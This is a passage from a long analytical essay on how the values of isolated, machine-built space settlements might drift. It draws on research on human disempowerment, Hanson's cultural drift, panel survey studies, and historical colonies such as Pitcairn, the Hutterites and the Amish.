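In a settlement that machines built and can run by themselves, residents may live full lives and hold elections, but they do no work that the machines couldn't do more cheaply. If half the residents fell ill, production would carry on as before. Because nothing depends on them, they exert no implicit pressure.

People might still have explicit control. One participant in the discussion of Kulveit's essay, who lives in Belgium, said that even if his labour became worthless, he would have his savings, the police would protect his property, and a government that let people starve would lose the next election. Cancelling the election would be a coup, which is a danger people already knew about.

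Kulveit and colleagues would reply that public support leaves it to the state to keep serving people. A government that lives on machine income and hands it out to citizens gains power over them and loses one of its main reasons to listen to them. I don't think this refutes the Belgian, since good rules can last a long time. But only the rules would then keep the government serving its citizens. On Earth, a government that ignores its voters may still need them as workers and soldiers.

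 In a settlement run by machines, nothing stands behind the rules if they fail.

The founders could try to make people necessary on purpose. They might require a human signature on every major decision, but that gives people a veto only for as long as the rule lasts. For the settlement to really depend on people, there must be something the machines can't do. The founders could, for example, send machines with no knowledge of how to repair the reactor and teach the skill only to residents. But machines able to build a town around another star could probably work it out, and the residents would have good reasons to let them, because the repairs would be dangerous and an epidemic among the repair crew could kill everyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more a limit on AI costs, the harder people will try to get round it, and they regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. Also, needing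 two hundred reactor technicians would give a settlement a reason to look after those two hundred people, but not the few thousand other residents.

### One settlement or many

Competition is central to the floor as Kulveit and colleagues describe it. Cultures that badly weaken their communities tend to disappear when other communities outcompete them. A lone settlement has no competitors, so a harmful culture could last there for a long time. If deaths exceeded births by 1% of the population each year, a settlement of 5,000 would take about 230 years to shrink to 500. Nine generations would live under the culture before it disappeared along with the settlement.

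Suppose that in each generation a settlement has a 1% chance of adopting a culture that destroys it. A single settlement then has less than a 2% chance of lasting 400 generations. Among a hundred settlements with the same risk, about one fails in each generation, and if neighbours resettle the empty sites, nearly all the sites will be inhabited at any given time. The floor therefore protects the population of settlements fairly well, but it doesn't protect the people in a settlement that fails.

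Having neighbours also lets people learn that an idea is deadly without dying from it. As one participant in the Xhosa discussion noted, people can see when a group that takes up an idea begins to suffer, and this limits how far the idea spreads. A belief that everyone adopts at once has no such check. Founders could get some of this protection around a single star by building several habitats with separate food supplies and governments. The habitats would have to be close enough to resettle one another but separate enough not to all adopt the same fatal idea, and constant radio contact would make that separation hard to maintain.

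### Settlements that expand faster

Another problem when there are many settlements is that those that keep people necessary may spread more slowly. Suppose two groups travel ten light-years at a time at a tenth of the speed of light, so each trip takes a century. The first group's machines need 20 years to build up a new site and launch the next ships. The second group waits 100 years before launching, until it has raised enough people to run the site. After 12,000 years, the first group has travelled 1,000 light-years and the second 600. If stars are evenly spread and the groups don't interfere with each other, the first has reached about 4.6 times as many stars.

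Hanson argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that if nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, including how long they stay at each stop and how many ships they send on. Colonists far enough out would be descended from those who had always put speed first, and would mostly value whatever kept them in front. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* extends this argument to values in general. It treats competition within a civilisation as much stronger than competition between civilisations, unless the civilisation fixes its values early. Assadi describes an extreme outcome in which settlers who want to use resources only to make more settlers gradually outcompete all others.

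The best reply is that colonists with very different aims all have a reason to expand first and enjoy the results later. Settlers who care about happy lives could expand as fast as anyone, then work on making lives happy once the frontier had moved on. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* accepts that this could leave little difference in how fast groups expand for selection to act on, and concludes that the strength of the effect is uncertain. But the reply works much better for values that machines can carry as instructions than for a society that depends on people. A probe can carry the founders' wishes with almost no loss of speed. A society that postpones its need for people doesn't depend on them in the meantime. A group that wanted human residents could send machines ahead and raise people afterwards, but the settlement would already have been running without them.

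Selection also needs many rounds to work. *Space races* notes that Hanson's model has short hops and therefore many generations of colonists, while long-range settlement would have few, so selection might favour different strategies. With hops of 1,000 light-years, each trip in the example above takes 10,000 years, and an extra 80 years at each stop slows the second group by less than 1%. One reader of *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* similarly argued that if very efficient propulsion is possible, even mildly expansionist civilisations would travel at close to the speed of light.

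In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says that the kind of colonists who prevail will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Assadi names three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, firm agreements between the main powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Since messages between stars take years, the first two would probably have to be in place before the ships left. The third would require less coordination. If star systems are easy to defend, a slow settlement can keep its own star and way of life while faster groups take most other stars.

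Defences don't help against competition inside the settlement. In one scenario from the discussion of *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, people who want expansion only if it is safe join the expansion projects to make them safer. They slow the work down, so the projects gradually push them out, and the few who stay have stopped objecting. Residents who insisted that every new site depend on people could likewise be pushed out or give up their demand.

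## How fast do human societies change their values?

Residents who give up a demand so they can stay on a project are a small example of what Hanson thinks happens to whole societies. He responds to the idea that people anchor a settlement's values by arguing that human cultures change their values quickly, with or without machines. Surveys have tracked people's values for about fifty years, long enough to test that claim, but only over a small part of the time a settlement might last.

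### What the surveys recorded

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Kiley and Vaisey note in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020) that three decades later so few people held this view that the General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, dropped the question. American support for same-sex marriage grew from a small minority in the late 1980s to a majority in the 2010s. At that pace, settlers could reverse a central part of their charter while many of the people who wrote it were still alive.

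People cite these two examples because the change was so large, and most values have changed much less. The World Values Survey has polled people in many countries since 1981. Hanson's *World Value Drift* discusses an analysis of 40 of its questions, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. Overall, the countries moved apart. The spread between national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Rich Western countries became more tolerant of individual choices, while averages in Asia and Africa changed little.

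Some countries moved in opposite directions from similar starting points. When first surveyed, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%. But on 13 of the 40 questions, countries' answers did not move further apart. In eight countries with long records, most of 56 attitudes barely changed in four decades.

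*Cultural Churn* measures how far a country's whole pattern of answers moves from one wave of the survey to the next, using 71 countries between 1989 and 2022. The index treats two waves as if they came from two different peoples and estimates how much of the variation in answers lies between them. A score of 0.014 means roughly that 1.4% of the variation lies between the waves, and the rest lies among people answering at the same time. These scores come from the *Supporting Information for Cultural Churn*:

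| Country | Average churn between waves | Intervals measured |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.004 | 1 |
| Australia | 0.008 | 2 |
| United States | 0.014 | 5 |
| China | 0.031 | 5 |
| India | 0.048 | 4 |
| Egypt | 0.075 | 3 |
| Latvia | 0.081 | 1 |

In the fastest-changing countries, values shifted as much in a few years as they differ between nations, while in the slowest they barely changed. Latvia's score covers the 1990s, just after Soviet rule ended, when several of its neighbours also scored high.

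Countries with strict norms and little tolerance for people who break them tended to change their values more. This is only a correlation, but it counts against the idea that a settlement could slow drift just by being strict.

So some of a culture's values can change within a generation, but most usually don't. We can't tell from four decades of small changes whether values are changing slowly without limit or staying within bounds, for the reason given in the random-walk example. An eighth wave of the World Values Survey, dated 2024–2026, came too late for these studies to include.

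### Changed minds or new people?

A society's average opinion can shift because adults change their minds or because young people with different opinions replace the old. Kiley and Vaisey tested which happens more, using panels in which the General Social Survey interviewed the same Americans three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

The study compared two models of how a person's answers vary over time. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one, so changes accumulate as in a random walk. In the settled dispositions model, each answer varies around a fixed personal baseline, which keeps that person's opinion from drifting.

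The models make different predictions about somebody who says yes in the first interview and no in the second. A person who has updated will probably say no again in the third, while a person with a settled disposition is equally likely to say yes or no. One question asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 switched between the first and second. If all 257 had settled dispositions, about 129 would have kept their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The difference is about 18 people, under 1% of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good.

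Most of the 183 questions gave similar results, and none showed lasting change in more than 5% of the sample. The questions with the most lasting change included those about confidence in the White House and in banks. The period covered a new president and a financial crisis, so people may have been applying the same standards to institutions that had changed.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analysed each panel separately with a different statistical method. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of 536 cases and active updating in 16%, with the rest unclear. Only three items showed evidence of updating in every panel: reading a newspaper, owning a gun and going to a bar. These are habits rather than values, and gun ownership continues until the owner gets rid of the gun.

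Four years is a short time in which to detect change in people. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used longer panels, some lasting decades, and found persistent change on most questions, but the change was small. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues infer from Lersch's figures, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, that people moved about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, where one standard deviation is the typical distance between a person and the average. They also examined 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and similarly concluded that adults do change, but only a little compared with the differences that already existed between them when the surveys began.

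Societies seem to change their values usually through younger generations replacing older ones. On several questions, including whether most people can be trusted, Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change only among people aged 30 or younger. Gay rights are a partial exception because many adults did change their minds, but differences between birth cohorts (people born at about the same time) still explain a large part of the American trend.

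If everyone moves the same way at once, the three-interview method counts it as a change in the average and ignores it when testing for updating. Vaisey and Kiley partly addressed this by fitting a model with no updating and no change in the average. That model was acceptable in 83% of cases, so the first method probably missed little in those years. It might miss more in a settlement during a crisis.

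### If residents live for centuries

Suppose medicine lets settlers live for 600 years as adults. If adults mostly keep the values they had at thirty, the founders would hold much the same values for centuries. They could also say whether they endorsed a change, so nobody would have to guess. Since a full habitat has room for a birth only when somebody dies or leaves, there would be few young people to think differently.

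How much longer lives slow value change depends on what makes each new cohort different. Young adults' values may always differ from the average among living adults by the same amount and in the same direction. In that case, if the population is stable and adults' values never change, the average takes half an adult lifetime to move by that amount. That is 30 years with 60-year adult lives and 300 years with 600-year adult lives, so living ten times as long would make value change ten times slower.

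The other possibility is that young adults adopt whatever values suit the conditions they grow up in, and those conditions change at a steady pace. The society's average values then lag behind those of the young by half an adult lifetime, but once all the original adults have died, the average changes as fast as the conditions do. If settlers lived 600 years, their average values would be 300 years behind but would change as fast as they would with shorter lives. Longevity therefore mostly delays change in this case, whereas it does slow change in the first.

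Small changes in adults also add up over 600 years. If a person's values move 0.07 standard deviations a decade, always in the same direction, the total is 4.2 standard deviations, which would take an average person well beyond almost anybody alive today. If each decade's movement is independent of the last, the typical total is only about 0.5. We can't tell which is closer because the surveys cover too little of a life that long.

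We also don't know why people's values settle at around thirty. One possible reason is that the brain ages, in which case a treatment that kept brains young might keep people's values changeable too. Another is that people settle into a job, a marriage and a circle of friends, so residents who started new careers every fifty years might become changeable again each time. In either case, six-century lifespans would slow drift less than the panel studies suggest.

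Leaders might matter more than ordinary residents, particularly in a small settlement. Forethought's report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reviews two pieces of evidence on what happens when rulers die. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg calculated that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

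Both can be right. Dictators often fall before old age can remove them, so ending ageing adds little on average. But in a regime stable enough for its leaders to die in office, as Stalin and Mao did, the next leader may change a great deal. An unageing ruler with a 10% chance of losing power each year has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting a century. If the annual risk is 2%, the chance is 13%. In a settlement with loyal machine police and no hostile neighbours, the annual risk might well be nearer 2%, and a ruler who stayed that long could preserve the founders' values or replace them.

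### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson attributes changes in modern values to what he calls cultural drift. Vallinder explains that in the study of cultural evolution, the term usually means random changes in how common a custom is, caused by accidents in who learns from whom. Hanson uses it more broadly. On The Jim Rutt Show, he says a culture may change because some versions of it win out over others, or because humans long ago evolved to respond to their circumstances in a certain way. He calls all other cultural change drift, and sees no reason to expect it to leave a culture better able to survive.

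*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic but doubtful essay, quotes Hanson's argument at length. A few centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them close to starvation. Many made mistakes, and famine, disease or invasion wiped out those that made too many. National cultures then absorbed the peasant ones, and elites around the world now share something close to a single culture. Because of peace and wealth, cultures hardly ever die. Meanwhile, conditions change very fast, and activists win admiration for changing norms further. Hanson concludes that selection is now weaker and has less variety to work on, while there is much more change for it to correct.

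He sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom. He forecasts that the world's population will shrink, innovation will stop in 50 to 100 years, and after some centuries the descendants of closed, high-fertility groups such as the Amish will build a new civilisation.

His comparison with companies is more useful for a settlement, because a large company and a settlement might each have a few thousand people. He says company cultures change fairly quickly, usually for the worse, even though managers can fire people and stand to make a fortune by fixing the problem. Industries improve mainly because good companies replace bad ones. Jim Rutt, the show's host, has turned companies round, in one case keeping only 10 of 110 employees. A settlement can't dismiss its residents, and if it is alone, no better settlement will replace it.

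The evidence for a single world culture is mixed. National values diverged on average between 1981 and 2022, when they should have converged if elites were steadily making everyone alike. In *World Value Drift*, Hanson accepts this as mildly good news, but replies that elites outside the West are probably closer to Western values than their compatriots are, that other people tend to follow elites eventually, and that there is still far too little variety. One reader asked what outcome it was too little for. The theory needs an answer, because without some estimate of how much variety is enough, it is compatible with almost any amount.

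Panel studies show that adults change slowly, so a society's values usually take a generation or more to change. This weakens Hanson's argument less than it seems to, because he thinks the main form of selection still acting on cultures is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries. Values that change in one generation are still changing faster than this selection can act.

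The innovation forecast is weaker. It relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas. Hanson cites Charles Jones's model, but *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that Jones says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, think that universities and laboratories have made innovation much less dependent on population size. Boyd would be more worried if the population fell to 100,000. A settlement would have far fewer people than that, but its machines could do the research and Earth could send discoveries by radio.

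Other critics deny that these changes are accidental. People argued, campaigned and voted for racial equality and easier divorce, so it seems odd to say that their societies drifted into them. Hanson can reply that choosing a change doesn't make it adaptive, since people also choose changes that make their culture less likely to survive. That answers the objection in his sense of "drift", but it doesn't show that these people have lost sight of what they valued.

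Vallinder comes closer to seeing changes in values as progress. He observes that almost every earlier period held at least some values that we find defective, and often horrifying, and he expects our descendants to say the same about us. He takes this as a reason not to fix today's values permanently. But a society whose values had merely drifted would also think badly of its ancestors, so our low opinion of the past is poor evidence of progress unless we can support it with reasons that people in the past would have recognised.

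### Would stable technology mean stable values?

Garfinkel thinks that technology and economic life drove much of the long-run change in values, and that the technology available at a given time favours some kinds of society over others. This suggests that Hanson may be looking in the wrong place. Forethought's report describes two ways technology can change values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, where those who accepted hierarchy did better. Printing changed which ideas could spread, and helped Protestantism to grow.

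Garfinkel does not claim that technology explains everything. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in southern China for centuries, despite fairly similar climates and crops. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can matter a lot and last a long time, as with Christianity in Europe and Islam in the Middle East. The effects of a technology can also outlast it. Vallinder cites research showing that societies that relied heavily on the plough, which took more physical strength than other farming methods, still have more unequal gender norms.

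The churn data fit Garfinkel's view reasonably well. National values changed faster where income per person, education and industrial employment were growing faster. Countries with income growth one standard deviation higher had churn about 0.4 standard deviations higher. Countries that were already rich tended to change less. But similar income growth doesn't always change values by the same amount. Hong Kong and Canada both roughly doubled their income per person between 2000 and 2021, and acceptance of homosexuality rose in both, but the gap between them widened by half.

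*Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) explains why stable conditions should preserve traditions. In its model, everyone chooses between two ways of living, and the environment determines which is better. Some people put effort into finding out which is better. The others copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes no effort and works well unless the environment has changed since somebody last checked. Copying becomes less beneficial as more people do it, because fewer people are checking, and the population settles where the two strategies are equally beneficial.

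Let *c* be the cost of checking as a fraction of the reward for choosing correctly, and let *d* be the chance in each generation of a shock that leads to a new draw of the environment. Following tradition and checking have equal payoffs when the share of people who follow tradition is (*c* − *d*)/(*c*(1 − *d*)). The table uses *c* = 0.4. Its last column shows how long half the population would take to adopt the better way after a change that made the old one wrong, if the shares of people following tradition and checking stayed the same.

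| Chance of a shock per generation | Share who follow tradition | Generations until half have adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36% | 1 |
| 10% | 83% | 4 |
| 1% | 98% | 46 |

In a very stable settlement, nearly everyone would live as their parents did. If conditions then changed, people might need more than a thousand years to adjust. During that time, though, checkers would do better than copiers and should become more common. Stability therefore protects the founders' values but makes mistakes harder to correct.

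Giuliano and Nunn tested the idea with climate records for seventy 20-year generations, from 500 to 1900. People whose ancestors lived through larger climate changes between generations now place less importance on tradition. Older patterns of women's work, polygamy and cousin marriage have persisted less in their countries. In the United States, children of immigrants from such places are less likely to marry within their ancestral group or speak its language at home. Giuliano and Nunn compared people in the same city, so the local climate can't explain that difference. They also cite a study of Germany which found that anti-Semitic attitudes persisted less over 600 years in towns with more trade and economic change.

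A settlement that stopped inventing things would therefore probably drift more slowly. All this evidence concerns how strongly people hold on to what they inherit, so it gives a reason to expect slower drift, but no reason to expect values that have already changed to change back. Garfinkel guesses that more than half of the change up to 1000 AD depended on technology and the economy. The rest could still be almost half the difference between a band of foragers and a medieval kingdom, which leaves plenty of room for drift. He adds that random drift may matter more if selection becomes weaker.

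Technology also can't be stable from the start. The first settlers would leave farms and open air for a sealed habitat where machines do nearly all the work, which may be a bigger change than any country in these surveys has gone through. New inventions would also keep arriving from Earth unless the founders refused to receive them. If the settlement's technology stabilized only in its third century, residents might already have new values by then, and stable conditions would preserve those rather than the founders'.

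### Which changes were drift?

Unlike Hanson's cultural drift, value drift depends on whether the earlier holders would have accepted the change after learning the facts and arguments. How the change happened gives some evidence of this. When adults change their minds after hearing arguments or getting to know people they had condemned, the earlier holders themselves have accepted the new view. The growing acceptance of homosexuality in Western countries is therefore a good candidate for endorsed change, at least among adults who changed their minds.

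Generational replacement is weaker evidence that people endorsed a change. Many older people heard the same arguments and died unconvinced. They might have changed their minds with more thought, or they might have understood the arguments and rejected them. Opposition to interracial marriage often relied on false beliefs about race, and many opponents also said they believed in equality before the law. If they had known the facts, many would probably have had to admit that their opposition conflicted with their own principles. I would count most of that change as endorsed, but the surveys alone can't establish this.

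Attitudes to obedience are harder to judge. Australians and Pakistanis started with similar views and moved apart, which would be surprising if both were responding only to the same facts and arguments. A parent in 1981 might agree that obedience matters less in a richer and safer country, and so endorse the Australian change. But if they moved apart because different ideas happened to be fashionable in each region, at least one of the changes was probably drift.

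Falling birth rates and the rise of farming show how far Hanson's cultural drift differs from value drift. A woman who had eight children because she had no contraception might be delighted that her granddaughters have two each. Their choice is cultural drift if it leads their society to shrink, even though she endorses it. Foragers who shared food as equals might have been appalled by the hierarchies that farming brought. Those hierarchies helped farming societies grow and win wars, so they were adaptive in Hanson's terms, yet the change may be one of the largest cases of value drift in history.

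These surveys don't show what people interviewed in 1981 would have thought after hearing the arguments of 2020. A settlement could get better evidence by interviewing the same residents throughout their lives, recording the reasons for their views, and asking the oldest of them about each proposed change.

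## What happened to values in isolated human settlements?

The countries in those surveys trade with one another and share films, so the best evidence about people cut off from home comes from islands, religious colonies and frontiers. The records are patchy, but some cover centuries. One colony gave up its founders' principles within about ten years, while one sect has kept most of its principles for nearly five hundred years.

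### The founder effect

When a few individuals start a new population, they carry only some of the parent population's genes. Biologists call this the founder effect, and it also happens with culture. A small group of settlers brings its own values, which may be unusual, and leaves behind any custom that none of its members practises.

Sometimes people abandon a custom without realizing what it did for them. Giuliano and Nunn describe how people in much of Latin America boil dried maize with limestone or ash before mashing it into dough. This helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents the disease pellagra, although the people who developed the custom didn't know that. Europeans took home the maize without the custom, and pellagra later spread among poor people in Spain and Italy who ate little else. Founders of a settlement might likewise drop a weekly day of rest as a relic and learn only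 later how it had helped people.

In Scientific American's *An Evolutionary Biologist Imagines the Future Traits of Space Colonists*, the anthropologist Cameron Smith suggests a founding population of about 2,000, mainly to keep the gene pool healthy. A random group that large would also closely match Earth's population on most values. If a tenth of people on Earth hold some value, a random crew of 20 has a 12% chance of including none of them, while in a random 2,000 the share will almost certainly be between 8% and 12%. But a larger crew doesn't remove the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. People willing to leave Earth forever probably care more about adventure than most people do, and less about staying near their parents.

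Chance continues to change a settlement's values after its founding. Suppose each resident adopts the value of one randomly chosen role model from the previous generation, and nobody invents new values. If there are *N* role models, two residents have a 1/*N* chance of copying the same one, so the probability that they hold different values falls by a fraction of 1/*N* each generation.

| Role models per generation | Variety left after 1,000 years | Variety left after 10,000 years |
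|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | almost none |
| 200 | 82% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 82% |

Chance alone has little effect in a settlement where all 2,000 people influence the young equally. But if the young mostly imitate 20 admired people, the settlement loses variety as fast as a village of 20 would.

### Settlements whose values changed

Pitcairn Island, in the South Pacific, is an extreme case. In January 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled there with six Polynesian men, about a dozen Polynesian women and a baby. The mutineers divided the land among themselves and treated the Polynesian men as servants. Within four years, five mutineers and all six Polynesian men had been killed. By 1800, the only surviving man was John Adams, who lived with about ten women and some twenty children. He taught the children from the ship's Bible, and when an American sealing ship arrived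 in 1808, its crew found a peaceful and devout community.

Adams changed a society's morals in less than a decade, but he could do so only because the society was tiny and everyone else who might have led it was dead. If his violent shipmate Matthew Quintal had outlived him, the children would have had a very different teacher. Adams's influence also didn't fix the island's values permanently. In the late 1880s, a visiting missionary persuaded the islanders to leave the Church of England for Seventh-day Adventism. In 2004, when about fifty people lived on Pitcairn, a court convicted six men of sexual offences, most of them against girls. Some islanders defended under-age sex as a local custom.

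A colony can also abandon its principles because doing so is profitable. Giuliano and Nunn mention the Puritans who settled Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua, and took up large-scale slavery and privateering. The Puritans arrived in 1630, and by the time Spain captured the island in 1641, it had about as many slaves as English settlers. Puritans with much the same beliefs founded Massachusetts Bay in the same year, and it stayed much closer to its founders' plan for several decades. But Providence Island had a climate suited to plantations, and Spanish treasure ships sailed past it.

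The American frontier allows a more systematic test, because thousands of places went through the same experience at different times. In *Frontier Culture* (2020), the economists Samuel Bazzi, Martin Fiszbein and Mesay Gebresilasse measured how long each US county had been on the frontier between 1790 and 1890. They used uncommon names for children as a sign of individualism, on the theory that parents who choose them care less about fitting in. Parents in frontier counties chose such names more often, partly because individualistic people moved there and partly because living there made people more individualistic. People in counties that spent longer on the frontier are still more opposed to redistributing income, over a century after the frontier closed.

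The same kind of selection would probably affect a space settlement, but frontier life might have the opposite effect there. Self-reliance helped people where land was plentiful and neighbours were few. In a sealed habitat everyone breathes the same air, and somebody who ignores the airlock rules can kill the rest. Living there might well make people more conformist than the settlement's founders.

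Long stability also doesn't mean that a culture will resist new ideas. Giuliano and Nunn cite Tikopia, a small Polynesian island, and Peri, a village on the island of Manus, which gave up their traditional practices for European customs within a generation. They write that these societies changed completely, which is too strong for Tikopia. Its people gave up their old religion but still have their chiefs. Tikopia's earlier stability may have owed a good deal to its lack of visitors. A space settlement that was stable for three centuries could similarly change within decades of receiving a new idea from Earth.

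### Settlements whose values lasted

The Hutterites are probably the best example of values persisting. They began in 1528, when Protestant refugees in Moravia, now part of the Czech Republic, spread a cloak on the ground and pooled their possessions on it. In the 1870s, about 400 of their followers founded three colonies in what is now South Dakota. Today roughly 50,000 Hutterites live in North America, and they still own their property in common and listen to sermons written in the seventeenth century. When a colony grows to about 150 people, it usually divides into two.

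The Hutterites' practice of common ownership is less continuous than it looks. They gave it up in the late seventeenth century and revived it in the 1760s, then gave it up again in 1819 and revived it in 1859. The group's early writings helped later believers see what had lapsed and restore it. Those writings were an anchor in the full sense, because they helped bring the community back after forty years or more. But this doesn't show that human nature was the anchor. The Hutterites had the same human needs when they drifted into private property, and they returned because some of them took an old text seriously.

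The Amish, a related group, have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to around 400,000. About 85% of their children choose to join the church as adults, and most of the others leave. Because they leave, the community's values change less than those of everyone raised in it. Suppose that in each generation, 15% of the children raised with the founders' values rejected them but had to stay, and that all their descendants rejected them too. Only 44% of residents would hold the founders' values after five generations, and 20% after ten. The Amish keep growing despite these departures because they have large families and can buy more land. Dissenters in a sealed habitat would have nowhere to go, and the settlement would have little room for large families.

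In *The Founding of New Societies* (1964), the political scientist Louis Hartz gave a more general explanation of why values persisted. He argued that a fragment of European society founded each colony, and that the fragment's ideas stopped developing because the colonists had left their opponents behind. French Canada preserved a feudal outlook, for example, and the United States a liberal one. Socialism arose in Europe out of conflict between liberals and an aristocracy, so the United States, which had no aristocracy, never developed a strong socialist movement.

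If Hartz is right, the founders' values would change a great deal at launch, because of who is chosen to go, and little afterwards. The theory is hard to test, because a historian can usually find some group in the home country that resembles the colony. It also underrates the effect of new conditions. Puritans founded both Providence Island and Massachusetts, and the two societies turned out very different. Still, his point about opponents is useful. A crew chosen for its agreement on the charter might go for generations without anyone having to defend it, and then have no good answer when someone challenges it.

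### How secure is the climate evidence?

Giuliano and Nunn found that traditions persist better where ancestral climates were steadier. If this is right, settlers would tend to keep their customs where the new place resembled the old one, which would help to explain the mixed record. But the finding is less secure than it first appeared. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) found that the article's description of its analysis often didn't match its computer code. After correcting most of the mismatches, they almost always got a smaller effect, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. In a later version of their paper, they say only that the corrected relationship is "more nuanced".

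Giuliano and Nunn (2024) reply in *A Note on “Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change”* that the original results are correct and that their conclusions hold under every change the critics propose. One disagreement is about the immigrant study, which was supposed to compare people living in the same place but treated all Americans outside metropolitan areas as living in one location.

When Giuliano and Nunn separated these people by state, children of immigrants from countries with less stable climates were still less likely to marry within their ancestral group in all four comparisons, but the effect was clear in only one, borderline in two and indistinguishable from zero in the last. Dropping rural residents also considerably weakened some of the results for Native Americans, though it removed most of the sample. The idea that stable conditions preserve traditions remains plausible,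 and the comparison between countries still supports it, but the evidence from individuals is too fragile for a settlement's founders to rely on.

### Crews and their languages

Experiments with isolated crews show how separation begins. In the Mars-500 project, six men lived in a mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days in 2010 and 2011, and their messages were delayed for much of that time. Mathias Basner and colleagues reported in 2014 that the crew had about five times as many conflicts with mission control as with one another. Winter crews at Antarctic stations also often come to resent their headquarters.

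This is evidence that trust was lost, not that values changed. Two of the six men accounted for 85% of the conflicts in Mars-500, so the result depends heavily on those two individuals. Lost trust would still matter to a settlement that relied on people on Earth to tell it when its values were drifting. Residents are likely to ignore objections from people who they think don't understand their situation, even when the objections are right.

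Speech can start to change just as quickly. Jonathan Harrington and colleagues recorded 11 people who spent a winter at a British Antarctic base, and in 2019 they reported the first signs of a shared accent. McKenzie and Punske (2020), in *Language Development During Interstellar Travel*, consider change over generations. English speakers from many regions who settled in New Zealand in the nineteenth century had formed a new common dialect within three generations. German settlers in Texas had only partly formed one in the same time, perhaps because English speakers surrounded them. McKenzie and Punske expect a crew's children to develop their own dialect even if the ship's schools strictly teach the English of Earth, and they think residents might exaggerate the differences to show that they belong.

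McKenzie and Punske also argue that small communities change their languages faster, because a new usage can soon become the norm. Icelandic is an exception. Few people have ever spoken it, yet modern Icelanders can read their medieval sagas with fairly little help, while the Norwegian their ancestors left behind has changed much more. McKenzie and Punske themselves say that languages have no regular rate of change.

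The danger for a settlement is that residents keep the charter's wording but forget what it meant. The US Constitution of 1787 promises to protect the states against "domestic Violence", which then meant riots and rebellions. Many readers today would take it to mean violence in the home. Machines could translate the charter into each generation's speech, but most residents would then know the founders' values only through that translation.

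McKenzie and Punske suggest that the old language might survive mainly in rituals, as Latin did in the Catholic Church. Something similar happened among Japan's hidden Christians. The government banned Christianity in the early seventeenth century, and the last priests were gone by the 1640s. Families went on worshipping in secret and passed down Latin and Portuguese prayers that they gradually stopped understanding. They preserved a great deal over two centuries without outside help. When priests returned in the 1860s, many of the hidden Christians rejoined the Catholic Church, but others no longer accepted its authority to correct them, because they preferred the religion their grandparents had taught them.

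### Would settlements that grew apart be dangerous?

In a 2018 Nautilus article, the philosopher Phil Torres argued that space settlements' values would drift apart. People on different worlds would evolve differently, redesign their own bodies and minds, and develop their own religions, governments and languages. Eventually they would find one another's motives hard to understand, and some might doubt that the others could feel pain.

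Torres thinks that war would follow even if everyone wanted peace. A civilisation that can't tell what its neighbour intends will build defences, and the neighbour may mistake these for preparations to attack. On Earth, a government can keep the peace between citizens who distrust each other, but no police force could cover distances that light takes years to cross. Threats of retaliation would fail too, because with so many civilisations, a victim might not know who had attacked it. A civilisation that feared a future attack might therefore strike first. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, lists Torres among several recent writers who think space colonisation could cause suffering on an astronomical scale, but doesn't try to settle whether they are right.

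The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He doesn't dispute that settled worlds would diverge, but he denies that they would fight. An invasion fleet would take decades or longer to arrive, and the defenders could destroy anything worth stealing before it arrived. The attackers could use billions of undefended stars instead. A movement that wanted to spread its beliefs could do it by radio with far fewer resources.

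Ćirković adds that people will diverge on Earth too, where they can reach one another's cities far more easily. He argues that if diversity is reason enough to stay out of space, it is also a reason to suppress diversity on Earth, and that attempts to impose uniformity have caused many of the worst crimes in history.

Ćirković is convincing about plunder and conquest but less so about fear, since a world that only wanted to destroy a feared neighbour wouldn't need to occupy it or carry anything home. He answers that aggression comes from biological evolution, and that descendants who are no longer biological will probably lose it. But the same change would remove the inherited psychology that is supposed to keep a settlement's values human. These descendants would be less warlike because their values had drifted far from ours. Biological residents would keep more of our values, but they would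 also keep their territorial instincts.

### Could a settlement shut out foreign ideas?

If beliefs travel easily by radio, founders who feared drift might try to keep outside beliefs out. On Earth this takes constant work. Parents who want to protect their children from mainstream culture have to check every book and find like-minded families nearby, and their children may grow up without the skills to earn a living outside their community.

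AI tools could remove much of that disadvantage. They could write thousands of enjoyable novels that fit a community's beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. If machines did all the work, children would lose little by never learning how outsiders live. With treatments for ageing, the elders who wrote the rules might still be enforcing them a thousand years later. A remote settlement could keep out other ideas more easily than any group on Earth, because all information from outside would arrive through a few antennas.

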